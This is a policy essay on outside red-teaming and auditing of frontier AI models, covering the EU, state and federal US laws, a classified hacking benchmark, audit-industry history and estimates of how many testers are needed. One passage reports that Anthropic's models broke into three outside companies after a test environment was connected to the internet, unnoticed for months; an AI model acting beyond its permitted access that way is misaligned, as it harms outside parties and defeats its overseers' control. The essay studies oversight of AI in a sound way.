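Testing improves safety only if somebody acts on the results. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined how often developers do so. They reviewed 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

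Most of these findings didn't clearly need a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate company response to each of the 179 findings. The response had to be a particular step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to have documented the step publicly and explicitly connected it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86%.

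Companies may have fixed some of the 154 dangers without documenting it. If a tester reported a jailbreak and the developer blocked it within a week but mentioned only "improved robustness" in its next system card, the study would count that as no response. SecureBio has described how OpenAI corrected an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio warned it, but under the study's definition a fix like that counts only if the company documents it too. Developers also have a legitimate reason to be vague, since a detailed description of a fix can show attackers where to look.

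Other features of the study could bias the figure in either direction. Companies had only a few months to respond to the findings from summer 2026. On the other hand, the researchers worked from published reports, so they couldn't count findings that a confidentiality agreement kept private, and a company's announcement of a fix doesn't prove that the fix worked. Deciding whether a response is proportionate also takes some judgment. Casper co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for more outside scrutiny of developers, so it would be useful for someone with less of a stake in the question to repeat the coding.

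The study is better evidence about accountability than about safety. Outsiders can confirm a suitable response to only 25 of the 179 findings. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the other 154 findings, 77 significant risks would remain, and nobody outside the companies could say which. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty with little effort by stating, for each published finding, whether they had fixed the problem, disputed it or decided to accept it. They would not have to describe the fix.

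The researchers found documented cases of policymakers taking up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

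## Laws that require or invite outside testing

By December 2026, the EU and California had laws in force for frontier models, New York and Illinois had laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and a federal bill was before Congress. All of these measures mention outside evaluators, but few require an outsider to attack a model, and most of the checks they do require could be done by reading a company's files.

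### Europe's code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who must do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, partly settles this. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, which may include red-teaming, and to have qualified independent outside evaluators test them too. Signatories must always assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

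A provider can do without outside testers in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when the provider searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, given how few people can test for biological weapons or loss of control, but it also means that a provider can skip outside testing because testers are scarce. That excuse would be hard to believe for ordinary jailbreaks, since several firms sell that testing.

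The code also covers the period after release. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators for testing. These commitments are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, although the provider still decides which evaluators qualify.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out. The Act still allows internal testing by providers that haven't signed.

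### Publishing a plan in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Their main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to the same amount for a first violation and has already opened registration, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

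*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) explains that California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. The aim is to learn enough about the risks to write better rules later. This is a reasonable plan for a field without settled methods, but it depends on somebody being able to do the verification. The paper concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

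Neither state requires an outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely following the other two laws, with an audit added. The text that the Illinois Senate passed shows how little outside testing this template requires. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The report it publishes with each new model must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. On a plain reading, a developer that involved none could comply by saying so.

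The template also covers only a small part of what red-teamers test. SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that writes phishing emails, gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a teenager to self-harm would rarely pose a catastrophic risk under this definition, so a developer could stop testing for all three behaviors without breaching its duties under the template.

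In July 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as only the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York, leaving out Connecticut despite its SB 5. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) called the Illinois law the first to require independent audits.

### Auditing the plan in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification. However, the auditor mostly verifies whether the developer did what it had promised.

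Under the Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. The auditor also lists material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The text doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that earns money installing the developer's models for other businesses could do the audit.

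Suppose one developer promises that ten outside experts will attack each new model for four weeks before release, but gives them only two. A second promises to "consult outside experts as appropriate" and consults one for an afternoon. The auditor would have to report that the first developer broke its promise, which could lead to a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The second developer would be in compliance even though it tested far less.

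The law somewhat discourages developers from weakening their promises in response. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Several developers already use outside testers and would be embarrassed to drop them publicly. SB 315 may therefore preserve the red-teaming that developers have already promised, without giving them much reason to promise more.

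The auditor's access is also better suited to reviewing documents than to attacking models. The developer must provide all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The clause doesn't mention access to staff, computer systems or models.

SB 315 protects safety staff who tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. It does not list auditors or outside evaluators among the recipients. An employee dismissed over communications with METR, as in the situation Tomek Korbak described, would probably need protection from another law.

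### Judging whether the plan is good enough

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require more outside checking, at least at the biggest companies. "Large" developers, those that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would need an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's. "Very large" ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization".

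Counting spending as well as revenue improves on the states' approach. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on models and earned $100 million in three years would have to undergo the federal audit but not the Illinois one.

Unlike an auditor, the verifier has to decide whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would get timely access to records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The developer could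 face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation of the verification duties.

This procedure would directly address the problem Casper and colleagues found, because a developer could no longer leave a serious finding unanswered.

The bill doesn't specify how to measure adequacy. Its rules for verifiers never mention red-teaming, and verifiers would propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence. One applicant might propose months of attacks on the safeguards, and another a review of the developer's own test results. If the Commerce Department licensed both, a developer could hire the second. Weighing benefits against risks makes disagreement even more likely, because two verifiers would have to agree on both the value of a faster search for new drugs and the chance that the same model helps someone make a pathogen.

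Some provisions guard against lenient verifiers. The department could license a verifier only if it found every element of the applicant's plan adequate. It would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, or if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected and the verifier hadn't warned about the problem. The department could also order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one. The effect of these powers would depend on whether the department had people who could recognise a weak test.

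Specialist red-teamers could get work as subcontractors, but the bill would hold them to the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier. The department would write those rules, which would have to ensure independence from the AI industry. Gray Swan, which sells its services to developers, might not qualify.

The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. It doesn't clearly protect them from a developer that sues because an honest report hurt its sales, which is the danger that worried Brundage and colleagues.

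Its drafters evidently expected a shortage of verifiers. Very large developers would have to hire one starting a year after the department licensed the first organisation able to take a client, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough. Tying the duty to a licence is more realistic than setting a fixed date, but a single licence would set the deadline for every such developer, and one organisation might not have enough staff to serve them all.

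The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026. Unless Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). This was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement of this kind.

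One part of the bill could temporarily reduce outside checking. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it would bar states from imposing new obligations for auditing, transparency and incident reports on catastrophic AI risks, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the bill passed in 2027, it might displace Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. The federal compliance audit would start a year after enactment and could fill the gap fairly quickly. Verification would take longer, because the department would have 180 days to write licensing rules before the one-year period could begin.

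A smaller bill, H.R. 9333, would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws, with a national database. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, report that a House committee approved the bill 35–0 in June 2026. It would give people who test without an invitation somewhere to send their findings, but it wouldn't oblige developers to act on them.

### The government's secret hacking test

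The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave federal agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

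Thirty days would be much longer than the few days that some private testers say they get. But the order calls for a capability evaluation, so a high score wouldn't show whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal from using it to hack. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, had required developers to report their red-team results.

The order rules out compulsory licensing, and developers can decline to take part. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that voluntary participation could leave gaps in coverage. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Developers aware of this may not feel free to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much official machinery it creates.

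The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that it would not say who had seen the document. On 10 September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

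By then the secrecy had provoked opposition. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published. Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies can prepare more easily because they have read the rules, which most open-source developers haven't.

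A more basic criticism is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody outside can catch mistakes, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, while the government keeps the final decision. Many of the centres' staff already have security clearances and laboratories, and because the centres' contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers.

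National security is a good reason to keep the test itself secret. A realistic hacking test may contain software flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing those flaws would help attackers. The tasks could also reveal which kinds of attack the NSA fears most or knows how to carry out. A developer that knew the questions could train a model on them, or train it to score just below the threshold.

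These reasons justify hiding the tasks, the answers and perhaps the exact threshold, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the rest of the framework. An attacker gains little from knowing how a developer applies, how it can dispute a decision or what makes a company a trusted partner. Outsiders with security clearances could also check the secret parts without publishing them, so secrecy doesn't require the NSA director to be the only judge.

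### What developers will have to buy

The table separates laws that should lead developers to buy attacks on their models from those that mainly require documents or compliance checks.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | What outsiders must do | Criteria | Maximum penalty | Demand for red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, if the provider has signed the code and no exception applies | State of the art, with no agreed method | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
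| California SB 53 | In force | Large frontier developers | Nothing compulsory | The developer's framework | $1 million per violation | Indirect |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Nothing compulsory | The developer's framework | $1 million for a first violation | Indirect |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Audit compliance every year | The law and the developer's framework, with no settled audit method | $1 million, then $3 million | Little beyond existing promises |
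| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | Large developers, by revenue and spending | Audit compliance every year | The developer's framework, with no settled audit method | $1 million per violation per day | Little beyond existing promises |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Bill | Very large developers | Judge whether safeguards are adequate | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, with methods left to verifiers | $1 million per violation per day | Likely, if licensed methods include attacks |
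| Executive Order 14409 | Framework finished but unpublished | Developers that volunteer | Government tests hacking ability | Classified benchmark | None | None for private testers |

So far, only the European rules give many frontier developers a direct reason to pay outsiders to attack their models, though a provider might satisfy the code with other kinds of evaluation. The American state laws create work for lawyers and auditors. Some of that work is useful because it checks whether companies keep their published promises to red-team, but an SB 315 auditor would not necessarily have to find any jailbreaks.

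Several jurisdictions have required testing or audits before there is an agreed way to do them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required state-of-the-art testing since August 2025, but ISO is still preparing its specification for red-teaming. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company finances, but nobody has yet written any for frontier safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure are still notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement on the key risks.

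Requiring outside testing before a standard exists is defensible, because few firms will invest in testing methods until someone has to buy them, and a regulator that waited for a finished standard could wait for years. The risk is that the first auditors will define adequate testing as whatever is easiest to check, such as whether a red-team exercise took place on the promised date.

Some states have started to regulate auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California has enacted SB 813, which requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of them. If California's working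 groups move quickly, Illinois's first auditors may have a standard to adopt in January 2028. Otherwise, each developer will choose an auditor that has to decide on its own method.

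## What it would take to build a testing industry

At first, few companies had to buy penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into their computer systems, or financial audits, which check their accounts. Both professions grew because companies had to start buying the service, somebody decided who was competent to sell it, and outsiders gained a reason to believe the results. AI red-teaming has only partly met these conditions.

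### How penetration testers found their customers

Some companies paid testers to try to break into their systems before any rule required it, but the payment card industry made these penetration tests routine. In 2004 the large card companies combined their security rules into one standard, PCI DSS. It requires many businesses that store or process card details to arrange a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to their systems. A business that ignores the standard risks fines or losing the right to take cards. The card companies enforce the standard through contracts, so they didn't have to wait for a law.

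The standard lets a business use its own staff if they are qualified and independent enough, much as the EU AI Act allows internal testing. A rule like this creates plenty of demand for tests but doesn't guarantee good ones, because a business can comply with the cheapest acceptable test.

CREST, a non-profit founded in Britain in 2006, accredits testing companies after reviewing how they operate. It also examines the competence of individual testers, partly by having them attack practice systems. Customers who can't judge a tester's skill can at least check for accreditation.

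The Bank of England went further in 2014 with CBEST, a testing scheme for important financial firms. One supplier researches who is likely to attack a particular firm and how. Another then uses those methods against the firm's live systems. The firm pays, but it has to choose accredited suppliers, and its supervisors see the results and follow up its plan for repairs. CBEST is probably the best existing template for red-teaming frontier models, because it starts from a threat model, tests the system in use and involves somebody who can press for repairs.

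Some of the conditions that helped penetration testers are missing in AI. A bank stands to lose its own money in a break-in, so it has a reason to look for weaknesses. Much of the harm from a jailbroken model would fall on people who have no contract with the developer. An engineer can often close a hole in a network by installing an update, whereas retraining a model to refuse one request may change how it answers others. Penetration testing firms could also recruit from a large pool of IT staff, but no similarly large group knows both how to grow pathogens and how to attack language models.

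### Audits came first and the overseer much later

After the stock market crash of 1929, US securities laws passed in 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to have their accounts audited, which gave accountants a guaranteed market. Professional exams and state licences determined who could do the audits, and private bodies wrote the accounting standards. Regulators contribute to those standards and oversee the process, according to a 2024 report on AI accountability by NTIA, a US government agency. NTIA considers the arrangement relatively effective, though not beyond criticism.

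Nobody outside the profession regularly inspected auditors' work until after the Enron scandal. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects them and can punish them. The same law stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. The board came almost 70 years after the first audit mandate. Several comments to NTIA proposed similar boards for AI, and these could start work at the same time as the first compulsory audits.

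*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) draws on financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits and that professional auditors should conduct them. The history of financial auditing supports the idea that such a requirement would create demand for audits, but gives less assurance that the audits would be good. *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the U.S. Securities Laws* (Applefeld, 2026) discusses a report by members of the US Senate on a major firm's failures in auditing several banks that collapsed in 2023, when the board overseeing auditors had existed for two decades.

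Financial auditors also have advantages that red-teamers lack. They compare accounts with detailed written rules, and they can trace a payment through invoices and bank statements made at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. A developer could keep comparable records fairly easily by logging which version of a model it tested, with which safeguards and with what result, but those records could not list everything the model might do in the future.

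### Paying red-teamers for harm and novelty

The ZEW economists start from the incentives of the people doing the attacking. Rehse and colleagues divide an exercise among four parties:

- The developer supplies the model and pays.
- An organiser recruits the testers and runs the platform they work on.
- Red-teamers look for inputs that produce unwanted behaviour.
- Validators check that the input fits the agreed use of the model, that the output really is unwanted and how severe it is.

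The red-teamers' pay depends on harm and novelty. Suppose validators score harm from 1 to 10, the organiser pays $100 a point, and a variation on a known attack earns a tenth of the full rate. The first person to extract a toxin recipe with a harm score of 9 would get $900, and someone who rewords the same attack would get $90. A new way to make the model mildly rude, with a harm score of 1, would earn $100. Many people in Gray Swan's competitions converged on one trick. This scheme discourages that, and it coordinates a large crowd without anybody assigning tasks.

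Separate validators matter because the payments give red-teamers a reason to exaggerate. Rehse and colleagues point out that red-teamers have often judged their own success in companies' internal exercises.

The developer pays more when there are more failures, so it has a reason to find and fix problems before the outside testers do. Rehse and colleagues add the standard economic argument that a company should bear the costs its product imposes on society. They suggest that governments could subsidise the testing to protect start-ups. They would also consider repeating the tests at regular intervals after release, since developers keep changing their models.

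Fixed rewards would work less well as models improve. In Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, some models took many more attempts to break than others. If the reward were the same for every model, a sensible red-teamer would attack the weakest, and the strongest might look safe partly because few people had tried to break them. The organiser could instead raise the reward for each model until somebody breaks it. The final reward would then be a rough measure of that model's safety, which fits the economists' stated goal of finding out how much money or skill it takes to make a model misbehave.

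A second problem is that the developer commissions the organiser. Rehse and colleagues want all the other roles to be independent of the developer, but an organiser who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to recruit lenient red-teamers. Their brief compares this to financial auditing, where the client also pays the auditor.

### Who should pick the auditor

The American government's latest arrangement leaves this choice to the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, a form of self-regulation that includes independent audits, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Desai (2026), who runs an assessment firm that would gain from stricter rules, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence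 requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking the choice of auditor away from developers. Congress would create a clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards, collects fees from participating developers and assigns an auditor to each audit. An auditor could then report bad results without losing its next job. The fees would also give new firms a steadier source of income than philanthropy.

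The fees are opt-in, which is a serious gap because the developers that most need an audit can stay away, while those most confident of passing have the most reason to join. Developers would need another reason to become members. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments build audit requirements into their purchasing, with stricter ones for health and defence. Staying outside a clearinghouse would then be expensive for a developer that wanted those contracts.

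Neutral assignment also requires several competent testing organisations. If only two can test a model's knowledge of pathogens, the clearinghouse can do little more than alternate between them.

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a different institution, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. A similar body for AI could draw on the companies' expertise and probably start sooner than a federal agency, but it would need enough independence from its members to fail one of their models.

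### Grading how deep an audit goes

Brundage and colleagues would have every audit state how much confidence it can support. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can do | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a system, switch off some filters, do limited red-teaming and read selected internal information | Yes |
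| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Remove every safeguard, do extensive red-teaming, repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | Inspect the inside of models and follow up any concern anywhere in the company | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Detect deliberate deception by the company | No |

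The higher levels examine the whole company because even a sound test of one model can give false assurance. An auditor might clear a developer's main chatbot while a riskier model runs inside the company with wider permissions. A model might pass and become more dangerous days later, when the developer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter. The public product might be secure while thieves can copy the weights from a research server and run them without safeguards.

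Brundage and colleagues want each finding to be published with its assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Automated checks would monitor the parts that change quickly, a new release or serious incident would trigger a review, and auditors would periodically examine in depth what changes more slowly, such as safety culture. This is a big improvement on an annual certificate, because a customer could see that a favourable result covered last month's version with its filters on.

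But the levels don't amount to a test standard. AAL-1 calls for "limited" red-teaming and AAL-2 for "extensive" red-teaming, but neither specifies a number of attempts or hours. Two auditors working at AAL-2 could therefore put very different amounts of effort into attacking the same model. Brundage and colleagues leave this to other bodies, including an accreditation programme with certificates for particular specialities and a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval.

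### Licences, insurance and public money

The FRONTIER Act would create demand by requiring the biggest developers to hire licensed verifiers. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that this would turn verification into a field of its own and attract engineers, auditors and security researchers. As evidence that self-reporting is inadequate, it describes how Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic learned of this only months later, when it searched its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The case shows that a developer can miss a serious failure, though an outside verifier would have caught this one only if it had been watching the right logs.

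Freedman and Hadfield think the expertise largely exists already, in organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, but that no system requires and rewards its use. By contrast, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner piece that also defends licensing, argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet and that a private market would attract the money and talent to invent them. Both could be partly right, since METR and its peers know how to find flaws but nobody knows how much searching is enough. If the tests don't exist, though, a government that issues licences in the first year will have to rely on applicants' promises to develop them.

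Supporters also disagree about what the government should specify. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals. Anthropic's would have the government's testing centre define the safety outcomes that models must reach. OpenAI's would have the centre set only the audit method and let each developer hire its own auditor. Fathom, which Freedman runs and which campaigns for licensed verifiers, calls OpenAI's the weakest. Its argument about outcomes is sound, because a company tested by an agreed method could still decide that a bad result is acceptable if there were no pass mark. But somebody would have to choose the pass mark, as with standards.

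*Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a milder version in which certification is voluntary. A government would authorise verifiers, and developers would seek their approval as evidence of meeting a higher standard. This avoids forcing anyone into an immature market, but it works only if customers, courts or insurers reward developers for being certified.

Insurance could give companies a financial reason to pay for red-teaming. Suppose two companies each want $50 million of cover for an AI telephone agent. One has a 1% chance of a claim for the full amount in a year, and the other has a 3% chance. An insurer that can't tell which is safer will charge each about $1 million, ignoring its own costs. A good red-team test would let it charge the safer company $500,000 and the riskier one $1.5 million, so the safer company should be willing to pay up to $500,000 for the test.

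Businesses are already buying something close to this. Desai describes a joint offering from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The offering combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical testing of its AI agents.

The calculation works much less well for catastrophes. Insurers have no history of AI-assisted pandemics to estimate a 1% or 3% chance from, and a single event could bankrupt them. A developer also has little reason to buy cover for damage far greater than its own assets, since it couldn't pay the full bill. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. The Decoder reports that Brundage's institute, AVERI, sees insurers and business customers as possible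 sources of pressure if governments don't require audits. Such pressure seems realistic for customer-service bots but much less so for biological weapons.

Public money could pay for shared resources that private testers have little reason to fund themselves. A bank of unpublished software flaws might cost millions and would be useful to every tester, but each would rather another paid for it. The same is true of secure laboratories and specialist training. NTIA recommended more investment in training students, and interface, a European think tank, has called for grants and competitions alongside stronger government testing. Unlike a mandate, these measures would increase the number of testers before anyone was required to hire them.

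### From 26 testers to 90

By a rough estimate, the frontier part of the industry would need about 26 full-time testers. If ten developers each release four models a year, and testers spend six person-weeks per model on each of five kinds of risk, the work takes 10 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 1,200 person-weeks a year. The estimate assumes that a full-time tester works 46 weeks a year.

Some of these assumptions have better support than others. Six companies signed the White House accord, but it left out Chinese developers and smaller American ones such as Reflection AI, so ten developers is a reasonable estimate. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 models between spring and November 2026. The European code requires providers to always assess four kinds of risk, but the first combines biological and nuclear weapons, which need different experts.

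The figure of six person-weeks is the least certain. Reflection AI's 1,500 contracted hours came to about three person-weeks for each category of harm. With six developers, four risks and three person-weeks per risk, the estimate falls to six testers. But Brundage and colleagues expect even an AAL-1 audit to last between a few weeks and a few months. If a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, spent eight weeks on each release, testing the ten developers' models would take 42 people.

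The average workload also understates how many testers the industry would need, because the work is concentrated before releases. If testers get each model for four weeks, the original 30 person-weeks of work take 7.5 people. With 40 releases scattered at random through the year, testers would typically be working on about three models at once. To have enough people at least 95% of the time, the industry would need to cover six at once, which takes 45 testers. If developers allowed only one week, it would need 60 testers. Rivals often release models in response to one another, so the real peaks could be higher, and somebody would have to pay the testers during the quiet weeks.

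Specialization makes the problem worse, because a hacker can't fill in for a biologist. Biology testing would occupy about five people on average, but covering six releases at once would take nine. Competition would raise the number further. If three firms split the releases evenly and couldn't share staff, each would need enough people to cover three releases at once to be as well prepared as a single firm that could cover six. Together, the three firms would need about 68 testers, including 13 or 14 biologists.

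| Assumptions | Testers needed |
|---|---|
| 10 developers, 4 releases, 5 risks, 6 person-weeks | 26 |
| 6 developers, 4 releases, 4 risks, 3 person-weeks | 6 |
| 10 developers, 4 releases, a team of six for eight weeks | 42 |
| First row, with enough staff for surges and four weeks to test | 45 |
| The same, with one week to test | 60 |
| The same, with four weeks, split among three separate firms | 68 |
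| One pool, with four weeks and a second team repeating every test | 90 |
| 10,000 AI products, two person-weeks each, once a year | 435 |
| The same products, tested every quarter | 1,739 |

The last two rows cover businesses that build products on someone else's model. The figure of 10,000 products is illustrative, but it shows why product testing can support an ordinary competitive industry while frontier testing may not. Automation could sharply reduce the product-testing numbers.

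Even 90 frontier testers would be affordable. At $500,000 each per year, including computing and security, they would cost $45 million a year, less than half of one per cent of the $10 billion in spending that would help put a single developer in the FRONTIER Act's top class. Finding 90 suitable people, and persuading developers to give them four weeks, would be harder than raising the money.

### Captured, concentrated or falsely reassuring

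Critics of these plans worry that developers would end up controlling the industry meant to check them. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes the Center for Democracy & Technology's concern about both this kind of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers. To prevent capture, Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and new ways to pay auditors. Having a clearinghouse assign auditors would do more than any of these, because developers could no longer choose their own.

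Waiting periods would make it harder to recruit testers in such a small field. If testers had to wait a year before taking a job at a developer, some talented people would skip testing and go straight to the developer. A waiting period that applied only to companies a tester had recently audited would deter fewer people.

The risk that testing costs will shut out small developers is easier to avoid. The law can exempt them, as the FRONTIER Act's thresholds do, and a government can subsidise testing for the developers the law covers. Desai wants expectations to match the risks, so that smaller developers can afford to take part.

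Concentration is harder to prevent. Four accounting firms audit nearly all of the largest American companies, so if a regulator put one out of business, its clients would have only three left to choose from. Based on the capacity estimate, frontier testing could become just as concentrated, because each additional firm needs its own rare specialists. Fathom leaves open whether there should be one verifier or a competitive market. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a lead auditor hires specialist subcontractors. Several lead auditors could then share the same biologists, but a mistake by those biologists might affect every audit.

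False assurance is the most serious objection, because a bad audit can make people trust a system more than they would have with no audit. Desai gives the example of an assessor who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. A stated assurance level would help a careful reader, but a company could still advertise only that it had passed.

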